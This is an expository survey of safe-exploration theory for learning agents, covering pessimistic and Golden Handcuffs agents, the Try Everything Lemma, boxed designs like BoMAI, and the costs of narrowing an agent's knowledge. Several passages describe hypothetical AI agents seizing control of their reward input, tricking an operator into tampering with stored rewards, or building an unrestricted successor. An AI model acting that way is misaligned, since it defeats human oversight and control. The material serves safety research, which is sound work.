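The agent can do better than its mentor even when $\beta$ is very close to 1. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the two actions, heads and tails, give rewards of 1 and 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin and earns 3/4 on average. The agent only takes actions that the mentor would take, but with probability 1 it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

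Suppose an observer is testing whether the choices are slightly biased towards heads. The observer would probably never become 99% certain of a bias if the mentor made all the choices, but is sure to with the agent in charge. But reaching 99% certainty is itself an unprecedented event with a simple test, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to make the choice that causes it. Both theorems can therefore hold only if the mentor makes that choice. This happens when the agent brings the observer just short of 99% certainty and defers to the mentor, whose coin then lands on heads.

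An observer's suspicions are harmless, but the same thing can be dangerous. Suppose the agent leaves a gas valve open and the mentor strikes a match beside it. The theorem would still hold, because the mentor took the last action. To rely on the theorem, we have to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created, as well as in those the mentor would have reached alone.

### Golden Handcuffs

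Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent maximises ordinary expected value and gets its caution from its prior. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes environments in which the reward can drop to $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. An agent that is used to good rewards therefore believes it could lose a lot.

Suppose the robot can earn 0.6 per step by staying on the path, or try something new that will give the worst possible reward forever with probability $q$ and the best possible reward, 1, forever otherwise. It should refuse to try the new thing when $q$ is above 40% if the worst reward is 0, or above about 0.04% if the worst reward is $-1{,}000$.

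The agent has one or more mentors and hands control to them in two kinds of situation:

- At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor at random to take over for a short stretch, so that it can learn from the result. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does this with a probability of 1% at step one million, and the stretch lasts about 23 steps.
- Whenever the best value it can expect is $-1$ or lower, it yields to a mentor for safety.

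The safety proof again depends on hells that experience can't rule out. Take any environment that the agent still considers possible, and any program that reads the history and halts at some point. The prior also contains an environment that follows the original until the program halts and gives $-L$ from then on. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. As soon as $E$ happens for the first time, the agent gives a probability of at least roughly $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor, to receiving $-L$ forever. There is a constant $C$ such that if

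$$L \;\ge\; 2^{K(E)+C},$$

this possibility drags the value of any action that causes $E$ down to $-1$ or below. The agent never chooses such an action for itself. If it had nothing better to do, its best value would already be $-1$ or lower, and a mentor would be in control.

This improves on the pessimistic agent's guarantee in two ways. It has no chance of failure, and the required $L$ doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment, because every environment still in play comes with its own hells. It also says something about later occurrences. The agent can be the one to cause $E$ for the $n$th time only if

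$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1) \;>\; L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1,000, the mentors must have caused $E$ at least 36 times before the agent may do so itself.

Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the agent needs its mentors. With a discount factor of 0.9, they bound the expected number of steps spent on exploratory stretches.

| Steps | Exploratory steps, at most | Share of the total |
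|---|---|---|
| One million | 345,000 | 35% |
| One billion | 52 million | 5% |
| One trillion | 6.9 billion | 0.7% |

Over its whole life, the agent hands over control for safety for at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$ steps on average. This limit holds because the agent hands over only when it expects negative rewards. These never arrive, so the environments that predicted them lose weight. With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w(\mu) = 0.001$, the limit is about 69,000 steps.

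But an $L$ of 1,000 protects against very little. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ that the theorem requires. If $K(E)+C$ is 30, $L$ has to be about a billion. The limit on safety handovers then rises to 74 billion steps, and the bound on the agent's performance guarantees nothing until the agent has run for more than $10^{58}$ steps. The agent may do far better than its bounds, but this has not been proved. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

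### Replacing the ideal predictor

The Golden Handcuffs agent isn't computable, so any working version would need a learned predictor in place of the ideal one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines which guarantees would still hold. A learned predictor can be almost as good as the ideal one on average over the histories that occur in training and still be wrong about actions that never occur there. It may wrongly predict excellent results from one of these actions, and an agent that plans with it will be drawn to that action, though the ideal predictor would have made the agent wary of it.

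Suwandi shows how to set a threshold cautious enough that the approximate agent never misses a handover the ideal agent would make. But an average error can be concentrated in rare histories. If only one training run in a thousand reaches some history, the error there can be a thousand times the average, and Suwandi proves that this increase is unavoidable. Unfamiliar situations are rare in training almost by definition, so the assurance is weakest in the situations where the agent most needs it.

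Matching the ideal agent's decisions about when to defer doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids the event either, as Suwandi shows with a counterexample. This makes sense because Ebtekar and Cohen's proof also depends on how the ideal agent ranks its actions while it is in control.

### Declining to act

The agent in *Learning When Not to Learn* has no mentor to ask, but it can abstain for a reward of 0. It treats each situation as a point in $n$-dimensional space, where distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The reward for acting is positive at the origin and changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance.

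With $T$ rounds to play, the agent always abstains at distances greater than about $\ln T$. It divides the region within that distance into cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and tracks the average reward in each cube. It acts in a cube until the average is so low that acting there must be harmful, even after a generous allowance for noise and for differences within the cube. From then on it abstains there too.

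The agent is thus pessimistic about distant situations but gives nearby ones the benefit of the doubt. It can afford to, because distance limits the damage. With $\lambda = 1$ and a million rounds, the trusted region ends at a distance of about 14, so no single mistake inside it loses much more than 14. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret grows roughly as

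$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}} \;+\; T\cdot P(\text{distance}\ge \ln T),$$

leaving out constants and powers of $\ln T$. The second term is the reward it may forgo by abstaining far from home. If the chance of a distance greater than $R$ is $1/R$, the agent abstains on about 7% of a million rounds, and still on nearly 4% of a trillion.

The paper proves that an agent in this position must be cautious. Suppose that acting gives a reward of 1 minus the distance, and that remote situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. An agent that always acts in the first round then has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Ordinary bandit algorithms would do this, because they start by pulling every arm once.

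Caution also fails if every situation is unfamiliar. In 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 with $\lambda = 1$, acting might give a reward of 1 every time or $-999$ every time. Both possibilities fit what the agent knows, and it can't find out which is true without acting. It forgoes 1,000 in the good case if it never acts, and loses at least 999 in the bad case if it acts even once. Averaged over the two cases, its regret is about 500 or more whatever it does, and this figure grows in proportion to the number of rounds. As in Kosoy's pair of environments, the agent has to risk disaster to get the information that would help it avoid one.

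None of these losses is strictly a trap. *Learning When Not to Learn* acknowledges that a long enough lifetime can make up for any single loss, however large. The agent also has to know $\lambda$ and the amount of noise in advance, or it can't tell how far its experience generalizes.

### What the agent forgoes

A rule against unprecedented events blocks good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose the robot's mentor has never delivered more than 100 parcels in a day. "More than 100 parcels delivered today" is a very simple event, so a sufficiently cautious robot will stop at 100, even if it could easily deliver another. The first valid proof of a famous conjecture is also a fairly simple event, because a short program can check proofs, so an agent that finds the proof might have to withhold it.

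If the mentor can go first, the loss is only a delay. Once the mentor has delivered 101 parcels without catastrophe, the robot may do so too, although the Golden Handcuffs agent may need to see it done many times. If the mentor can't do it, the loss is permanent. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that their agent can't reach an outcome that requires superhuman performance if that outcome is a simple event its mentors can't bring about. They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe.

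Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about how far their agent would surpass a human mentor. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should be able to exploit those patterns. This argument is reasonable for that value of $\beta$, but the safety bound in the example above required 0.9999999, and an agent that pessimistic can rely only on patterns it is almost certain are real. Nobody has shown that a single value of $\beta$ can be high enough for safety and still low enough for the agent to be much better than its mentor.

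The trade is most attractive where an unprecedented disaster would be irreversible but little would be lost by delaying an unprecedented success. Operators of a chemical plant, for example, can try a new procedure themselves next month, but they can't undo an explosion. The trade is much less attractive in drug discovery, where people would use the agent to find something new. Designers would want to let the agent propose unprecedented molecules but not release them. Neither $\beta$ nor $L$ can be used to allow one and prevent the other, because the effect of each depends on how simple an event is, not on whether anyone wants it.

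## What does such an agent end up knowing?

A controller runs a chemical plant with five controls and earns a reward of 0.6 per step. Engineers then connect a sixth control, a valve on a new bypass line. Opening the valve stops production for one step, after which everything goes back to normal, but the controller doesn't know this. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the valve once lowers its value from 0.6 to 0.54. (In the formal model the set of actions never changes, so the sixth control has to be one that was always there but did nothing until today.)

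### Allowing, trying and predicting

The controller may have a prior that allows the valve to have certain effects, experience of opening the valve, and the ability to predict what opening it would do. An agent can have any of these without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

A dogmatic prior gives some weight to every computable environment, so it doesn't rule out any computable effect of opening the valve, yet a controller with that prior may never open it. A controller may also keep opening the valve forever and learn nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses an agent that seeks the observations that are hardest to predict, so random noise distracts it from finding out which environment it is in. If opening the valve made a gauge move randomly, such a controller could keep opening it just to see the gauge move.

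A controller can also predict what the valve does without ever opening it. Suppose that opening the valve stops production for one step in every environment the controller considers possible. Its prediction is then correct from the first day, and even Inq would expect to learn nothing by opening the valve. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq's guarantees hold for any class that contains the true environment, so a narrower class can make Inq explore less without making it less accurate. If the true environment isn't in the class, the controller may never correct its mistake.

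### Knowing the results of one's own conduct

Suppose a Bayes-optimal controller assigns 10% probability to the hypothesis that opening the valve stops production for one step and then permanently raises the reward to 0.9. Opening it has an expected value of $0.1\times0.81+0.9\times0.54=0.567$, which is less than 0.6, so the controller leaves it shut. It would open the valve only if that probability were above 22%. The five old controls work the same way under both hypotheses, so the controller's belief stays at 10% however long it runs the plant.

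Its predictions about what it actually does are extremely good. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true environment gives it, and it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{o,r}\big(\mu(o\,r\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(o\,r\mid h_{<t}a_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

If the true environment has a prior weight of one in a million, the right-hand side is 13.8. A step on which the controller misjudges the probability of some outcome by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most about 1,400, even if the controller runs forever.

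But $a_t$ is the action the controller actually takes. If the controller never opens the valve, no term in the sum concerns opening it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the convergence result for any policy, so what the guarantee covers depends on how the agent acts.

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for Mentee that also covers its mentor's actions. If the mentor is the plant's operator and opens the valve once a week with the tank less than half full, Mentee learns to predict the results. The guarantee does not cover opening the valve with a full tank unless Mentee does this itself.

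### Knowing the results of every short plan

Inq has a much broader guarantee. Lemma 8 in Cohen and colleagues' paper states that for every number of steps $m$, every $m$-step plan $\alpha$ and every possible continuation $h'$ of that length,

$$P^{\alpha}_{\mu}(h'\mid h_{<t})-P^{\alpha}_{\xi}(h'\mid h_{<t})\;\longrightarrow\;0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

There are about 10 million ways to use five controls over ten steps, and the sixth control adds another 51 million. Inq learns to predict the results of all of them, although it will almost never carry out most of them.

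The proof bounds Inq's error by what it could still learn. At any step,

$$\big(P^{\alpha}_{\mu}(h'\mid h_{<t})-P^{\alpha}_{\xi}(h'\mid h_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;\frac{\text{information expected from the best } m\text{-step plan}}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the true environment has a posterior weight of 1%, and the most informative three-step plan is expected to yield a millionth of a nat of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Inq's error about any three-step plan is then at most 0.01. Since the expected information goes to zero and the true environment's weight doesn't, the error goes to zero too.

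The lemma guarantees only limited knowledge. Inq's predictions become accurate for ten-step plans and eventually for thousand-step plans, but they may never be accurate for plans of every length at once. Inq also may never identify its environment, because there is always a candidate it can't yet rule out in which the valve will start behaving differently a million steps from now. Leike and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian agents that become optimal. These agents' beliefs settle on environments they can't tell apart from the true one, but generally not on the true one alone.

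The lemma also concerns only what would happen *from the agent's current position*. Suppose that each opening carries a 1% risk of bursting a pipe and ending production forever. Inq keeps opening the valve, so with probability 1 it eventually bursts the pipe. From then on every plan yields nothing, and Inq can satisfy the lemma by predicting this. It may never have estimated the risk accurately while the plant was working, since even 100 safe openings are weak evidence that the valve is harmless. The lemma therefore doesn't ensure that an exploring agent understands a danger before it causes irreversible damage.

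### Optimal without knowing everything

An agent can become optimal while knowing much less than Inq. Leike and colleagues contrast BayesExp, which explores its whole class of environments and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, with Thompson sampling, which doesn't do this in some classes. Suppose the controller is uncertain only about whether the plant earns 0.1 or 0.3 per step while the valve is open. Opening the valve isn't optimal in either case, so a Thompson sampling controller acts optimally from the start but never opens the valve or learns which reward is correct. Inq would open it to gain up to one bit of information, even though that information could never help it earn more reward.

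This example works only when the class of environments is narrow. A class that contains every computable environment always includes one in which opening the valve is the best action, so Thompson sampling keeps opening it.

With six controls and a fixed exploration rate of 1 in 1,000, AIQI opens the valve at least about 1,700 times in ten million steps. It learns that opening the valve leads to a return of about 0.54, but it forms no expectation about pressure or flow.

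| Agent | Does it open the valve while the plant runs? | What its predictions are guaranteed to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Inq | Infinitely often | The results of every plan of any fixed length |
| BayesExp | Infinitely often | The results of every plan within its horizon, approximately, when it isn't exploring |
| Thompson sampling | Infinitely often | The results of its own conduct |
| Bayes-optimal agent | Only if it expects to gain | The results of its own conduct |
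| Mentee | Only if its mentor does or it expects to gain | The results of its own and its mentor's conduct |
| AIQI | At a fixed minimum rate | Its own return after any short plan |

The table assumes a class of all computable environments, except that AIQI's class has to meet the grain-of-truth condition.

### From optimality to testing, and from testing to knowledge

The Try Everything Lemma rules out a controller that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment but leaves the sixth control alone. The lemma applies because the controller's value stays well below 1, a program can recognise that the plant is running, and opening the valve is a computable behaviour. A controller that is strongly optimal in all computable environments must therefore, with probability 1, open the valve infinitely often if the plant runs forever. The proof also works for a weakly optimal controller,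 since opening the valve is a single action and the opportunity comes up regularly. For a controller that only has to come within 0.4 of the optimum, the same conclusion follows from the extension of the lemma derived earlier, which isn't a published theorem.

It is reasonable to infer that a Bayesian agent that tests everything comes to know nearly everything about its options. Lemma 8 proves this for Inq, but nobody has proved it for all such agents. For other Bayesian agents, the bound on squared errors ensures that predictions about the valve become accurate on the occasions when the agent opens it. On other occasions, the agent might still be wrong about what would have happened. It can't open the valve only on Mondays, for example, because a program can recognise Tuesdays and the Try Everything Lemma then requires the agent to open it on Tuesdays too. But there may be no program that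 can pick out the occasions on which the agent is wrong, because its predictions aren't computable.

A designer who wants to keep a controller from learning about an available control should therefore expect to give up the guarantee. This may not reduce reward in the actual plant. The valve is useless there, so a controller that never touches it and earns 0.6 is already optimal. It falls short only in plants where using the valve would increase the reward.

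### Competence without a world-model

Denying an agent a model of the world does not necessarily limit what it can do, since AIQI becomes nearly optimal without one. Suppose the valve is useful after all, and holding it open raises the reward to 0.9 after one lost step. AIQI would come to hold it open nearly all the time because its returns are higher when it does.

The lack of a model does matter when AIQI has to learn from someone else's records. Suppose the operators have always opened this useful valve, received a reward of 0.9 for one step, and then closed it out of habit. The average return after opening it was therefore about 0.57, which is worse than leaving it shut. A controller with a model of the plant can predict that the high reward lasts as long as the valve stays open, and calculate that holding it open is worth 0.81. AIQI would learn from the records that opening the valve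 is a mistake, because it cannot separate the valve's effect from the effect of what the operators did next. AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when the history contains enough information for some policy to act optimally.

An agent can also only get so far without some form of knowledge of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal as well as a history, and can achieve many goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence. It proves that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can extract a model of the environment from it. For example, we could ask the controller to open the valve 100 times and let it choose between two goals, seeing the pressure rise at most 40 times or seeing it rise more than 40 times. Its next action shows which outcome its policy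 treats as more likely. By varying the threshold of 40 and noting where the choice switches, we can estimate how often opening the valve raises the pressure.

If $P$ is the true probability of some transition, $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the extracted probability $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

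With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for $n=100$ and 0.024 for $n=1{,}000$. The agent may know much less about rare events. If opening the valve sets off an alarm 1% of the time, the bound for $n=100$ is 0.015, so the agent could treat the alarm as impossible.

AIQI doesn't contradict this theorem, because it pursues one reward and can't take instructions. When it leaves the useless valve shut, we learn only that it expects no gain from opening it. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent may not need such a model if its goals concern only the next step. Their environments have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, so there are no traps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or can't see everything. It adds that an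 agent might not need the true probabilities if its goals refer only to its observations. For instance, a controller that we judge by its gauges may never have to know about a leak that no gauge registers.

The variety of tasks therefore seems to matter more than the level of performance. A controller can maximise one number while knowing very little, but to carry out whatever its operators ask, it has to know what its controls do. Builders of general-purpose agents also aim for this knowledge deliberately. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends that agents acquire reusable knowledge of objects, physical dynamics and the consequences of actions, instead of a separate model for every task.

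### Knowledge without trying

An agent that hardly explores may still learn a great deal. The controller could learn how fluids flow through the plant's pipes from years of working the first five controls. If its prior favours short programs, it will then favour the hypothesis that the sixth valve obeys the same laws. A hypothesis that adds a particular exception for the valve, and takes ten more bits to describe, starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and no experience with the other five controls will change that ratio. So the controller may predict the valve's effect correctly before anyone has opened it, though this isn't guaranteed, because the plant could contain an exception.

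The controller could also learn by observing another plant. Suppose it receives readings from a sister plant with a valve of the same make, and is 95% sure that the two valves behave alike. It starts with a probability of 10% that opening its own valve raises the reward to 0.9. If it sees this happen at the sister plant, that probability rises to about 96%, and opening its own valve is now worth 0.80. The Bayes-optimal controller that would never have opened the valve now opens it at once. The on-policy guarantee covers only its predictions of the sister plant's readings, and it applies them to its own valve because of its prior belief that the two behave alike. A controller that thought the valves were unrelated would learn nothing about its own from the same readings.

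In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent can learn from records alone how to investigate something new. Each task had five variables, which influenced one another differently from task to task. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating records of the expert. In these records, the variable D never affected E, directly or indirectly.

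The agent then faced tasks in which D was the main influence on E, or lay on the path from the main influence to E. It discovered this by experimenting and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the optimal strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never seen. A language model trained only to predict text could also apply such strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

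The agent had learned from the records how to discover a new system's structure, but it still had to experiment on each one, because watching wasn't enough to reveal that structure. Similarly, a plant controller trained on records of operators testing new equipment might know nothing about the sixth control and never have tested anything itself, but need only a few steps to discover what the valve does.

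## By what means can a learner's knowledge be kept narrow, and at what price?

An agent has to test everything only if its class of environments includes the heavens, the dangerous events stay within its reach, and it never stops learning. A designer can try to remove any of these conditions, or can arrange the agent's rewards so that most of the world doesn't affect them. Cohen and colleagues don't ask how narrow a learner's knowledge can be, so the claim that these measures keep it narrow is an inference from the theorems. Each measure also has a drawback.

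### Leaving environments out

Suppose the designers of the delivery robot make it certain from the start that driving off the ledge ends all reward forever. In every environment the robot considers, it can then reach the best attainable value without driving off, so it can be strongly asymptotically optimal over that class of environments and never test the belief. The Try Everything Lemma no longer applies, because its proof needs the matching heaven environment to be in the class. Cohen and colleagues limit their result to agents that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment".

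The learner must be completely certain that the act does not lead to a heaven, because any weight on that possibility can still lead it to test the act, and if the act is deadly, one test is fatal. The designers must also rule out a heaven for every circumstance the learner can recognise, such as driving off in the rain or after the hundredth parcel. Nobody could list all these circumstances, but a structural assumption can cover them all at once, such as assuming that the result of driving off depends only on where the robot is.

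A learner that assumes it faces a plain bandit, for example, takes each arm to pay out at a fixed rate, whatever the time or the history. It still has to keep trying every arm, but it doesn't have to test whether an arm pays differently on Tuesdays or when pulled three times in a row, since every pull of that arm is evidence about the same rate.

If the learner also knows that arm 2 pays out at most half the time, it may be able to stop trying that arm. Suppose arm 1 pays out two times in three. With probability 1, the average from arm 1 eventually stays above 1/2, and after that the learner can ignore arm 2 without finding out whether it pays out 10% or 40% of the time. Knowing this ceiling is enough for Thompson sampling, but to stop Inq from trying arm 2, designers would have to tell it what the arm does as well as the most it could be worth.

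These assumptions harm the learner's performance if the true environment isn't in its class. Suppose that arm 1 pays out half the time, while arm 2 never pays out during the first million steps and always pays out after that. The learner assumes that each arm's payout rate is fixed, tries arm 2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise pulls the arm with the better average. When the change comes, it has recorded 20 failures of arm 2. It needs 21 successes to bring arm 2's average above 1/2, so it doesn't switch until step $2^{40}$, or about one trillion. A learner that allowed for a change of rate might switch after three successes, at about step four million.

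That learner recovers, but one that was certain arm 2 was worthless would not, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. Likewise, the robot will still believe that driving off the ledge is deadly after somebody builds a ramp there, even if it watches other robots use the ramp every day. Exclusion also protects only against dangers the designers have thought of, whereas a pessimistic agent doesn't need dangers to be listed in advance.

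### Taking away actions and surroundings

Designers who don't want to rely on the robot's beliefs about the ledge can put a fence along it, so that the fall is out of reach from the start. The robot's class of environments can stay as wide as before, and its guarantee can still cover the whole class, but the guarantee now compares the robot with the best it could do behind the fence.

An agent with restricted actions will still explore everything it can do with the actions that remain. If the designers remove the chemical plant controller's access to the bypass valve and the plant runs forever, a strongly optimal controller will still eventually carry out every ten-step plan that uses the other five controls, so the designers must ensure that none of these plans is deadly. Any barrier has to hold against every computable sequence of actions. For example, a six-digit code on a gate keeps out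 most visitors, but not an agent that will eventually type all million codes.

Other agents limit their own actions. Cohen and colleagues review approaches to safe exploration in which some agents take only actions that will probably let them return to their current state, and others take only actions that will probably lead to states similar to those they have already seen. Such agents need no external barrier, but the small risk in each action accumulates over a long life. If each action has a 99.9% chance of being reversible, an agent that takes a thousand of them has a 63% chance of doing something it can't undo.

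Parents control their children's surroundings in much the same way. Cohen and colleagues point out that for years parents try to keep a child's environment nearly ergodic in the respects that matter, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. In the online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one participant said that toddlers left to explore freely would investigate electrical sockets, moving vehicles, and dangerous plants and animals. Protected toddlers still become capable adults, which the participant took as some evidence that exploration can be powerful even with protections. The comparison is encouraging, but parents already know the dangers of sockets and cars, while designers may not know the equivalent dangers for a new kind of agent.

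Fencing a robot in means giving up whatever good lies beyond the fence. If the only bridge in town has a ledge, the fenced-in robot never delivers to the houses on the other side. It also never learns what crossing the bridge is like, though it may still work out that the houses are there.

### Making the outside world irrelevant to reward

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that should have no reason to act on such knowledge. The paper starts from a problem with AIXI. If a person typed in AIXI's rewards, it would take over the keyboard as soon as it found a way to keep control of it.

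BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) is an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It operates in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed.

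A human mentor, who is not the operator, does BoMAI's exploring by choosing all its actions in some episodes. Like Mentee, BoMAI defers to its mentor less often as it learns, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. BoMAI needs a mentor even in the sealed room, because an agent can do harm without any motive. If BoMAI explored by printing every possible message, it might print one that led the operator to do something disastrous outside, even though BoMAI had nothing to gain from it.

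The room makes it useless for BoMAI to interfere with the outside world, but BoMAI also has to believe this. Suppose that in one of its world-models the reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number stored in the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two models make identical predictions, so BoMAI can't tell from experience which is right. If BoMAI relied on the second model, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the stored number.

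BoMAI's prior is meant to favour the harmless model. Each world-model is a program that can store information on a tape of $\ell$ cells during an episode and on an unlimited tape between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, times a factor for the program itself. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can update it afterwards, when memory use is not penalised. A model in which outside events can affect the current reward has to track them on the $\ell$-cell tape. If this takes ten extra cells, the model's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand with $\beta = 1/2$, and by a factor of $10^{20}$ with $\beta = 1/100$. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also penalises the number of internal states a program has, because doubling it is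 equivalent to adding a cell of memory.

They call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode correspond to something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its single most probable model and plans with that. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\;P\big(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign}\big)=1.$$

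For any acceptable chance of failure, there is a memory penalty severe enough to meet it. The proof assumes that

- the true environment is among BoMAI's candidates,
- any model that is accurate enough about BoMAI's experience but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does, and
- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The room must also let no information out while the door is closed, or outside events could affect the current reward after all.

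The assumption about memory is the hardest to assess. As a preliminary test, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they found the agent with the narrowest neural network among those that scored above the median. The widest layer of that network had 20 units for a task with two state variables, and 1,600 for a difficult walking task with 24. For an easier walking task, also with 24 variables, the figure was only 400, so the size of an environment isn't all that matters. The networks also had to perform well in their environments, not predict them. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and they suggest testing whether modeling an environment takes more memory than modeling another that it strictly contains, which is all their assumption requires.

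The theorem does not establish how soon BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this would happen early, because BoMAI could quickly learn from mentor-led episodes that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect it to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

BoMAI's design keeps the agent's goals narrow but doesn't limit what it can know. Cohen and colleagues say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists even without observing it. They also expect that, given enough relevant data, BoMAI would learn an accurate model of cancer and propose new research.

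BoMAI is also limited to giving advice. It has no reason to pursue a plan whose rewards come after the episode ends, and nobody could use it to run a chemical plant directly. It benefits from convincing the operator even when its answer is wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a team could ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, to get better at judging proposals. They consider a misleading answer much less dangerous than an attempt to seize power, because people can keep adjusting the system until it works.

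### Ending the learning

People can also let an agent learn under supervision and then stop the learning. Cohen and colleagues write that people can dismiss BoMAI's mentor once they are satisfied with the agent, though this gives up any guarantee of further improvement. BoMAI would still learn from the results of its own actions. Developers can go further and freeze an agent's policy, so that it always responds to the same situation in the same way, whatever has happened in the meantime, and never has to test anything again.

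A frozen agent can't take advantage of anything new. Suppose engineers connect the bypass valve to the chemical plant the day after they freeze its controller, and holding the valve open would raise the reward from 0.6 to 0.9. The controller never learns this, so it misses a third of the available reward for as long as it runs.

Freezing an agent's learning can also make it less safe. Suppose a worn pump begins to leak whenever the controller runs it at full speed. Each such run reduces production and carries a 1% risk of fire. A controller that was still learning would probably slow the pump down because of the lost production, even if there had never been a fire. The frozen controller keeps running it at full speed, and each run adds to the overall risk of a fire.

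It is also hard to know when the agent is ready. If 3,000 supervised days pass without an accident, the operators can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000 per day. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per day would mean a 67% chance of an accident in the next three years. Supervisors who understand why the agent acts safely may be able to justify a stronger safety claim, but not from the accident record alone.

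The comparison with parenting implies an even higher standard. Cohen and colleagues write that by the time a child is independent, her beliefs are supposed to be accurate enough that, for the rest of her life, she always recognises when an unknown is too dangerous to investigate. No parent can guarantee that. A grown child keeps exploring and learning, and relies on what she learned earlier to decide what to leave alone. Parenting therefore keeps the ability to adapt that freezing gives up, but it requires trusting the agent's judgement about danger. Cohen and colleagues offer no theory of how to do this with an artificial agent, and suggest that one may be needed.

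### What a learner gains by choosing its own data

Developers may be reluctant to restrict a learner if unrestricted ones learn better. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that they do. It compares "tool AIs", which only provide information for people to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because people slow down any process they have to approve, and partly because a system that can choose what to look at, compute or try will learn more from the same effort.

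Much of the evidence comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples people label. In one toy problem that Gwern cites, this reduces the number of examples needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ from about $1/\varepsilon$ to about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict people's moves in the board game Go. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level and let it explore positions that never occurred in the human games.

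Gwern points out that because experts avoid the worst mistakes, their records don't show what those mistakes look like or how to recover from them. A system trained on such records may be "safe" in the sense that it isn't an agent, Gwern writes, but very unsafe outside routine use. Agents that learn from a mentor, including Mentee, have the same weakness.

The same freedom to choose data can be dangerous. Suppose the plant's controller has to find the highest pressure that a new kind of pipe can withstand, to within about 0.001. The limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each test shows only whether the pipe bursts. Engineers replace each burst pipe with an identical one.

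| How the controller chooses the pressure | Average number of tests | Average number of burst pipes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps of 0.001, starting from zero | 500 | 1 |
| Steps of 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 | 16 | 3 |
| Halving the remaining range each time | 10 | 5 |

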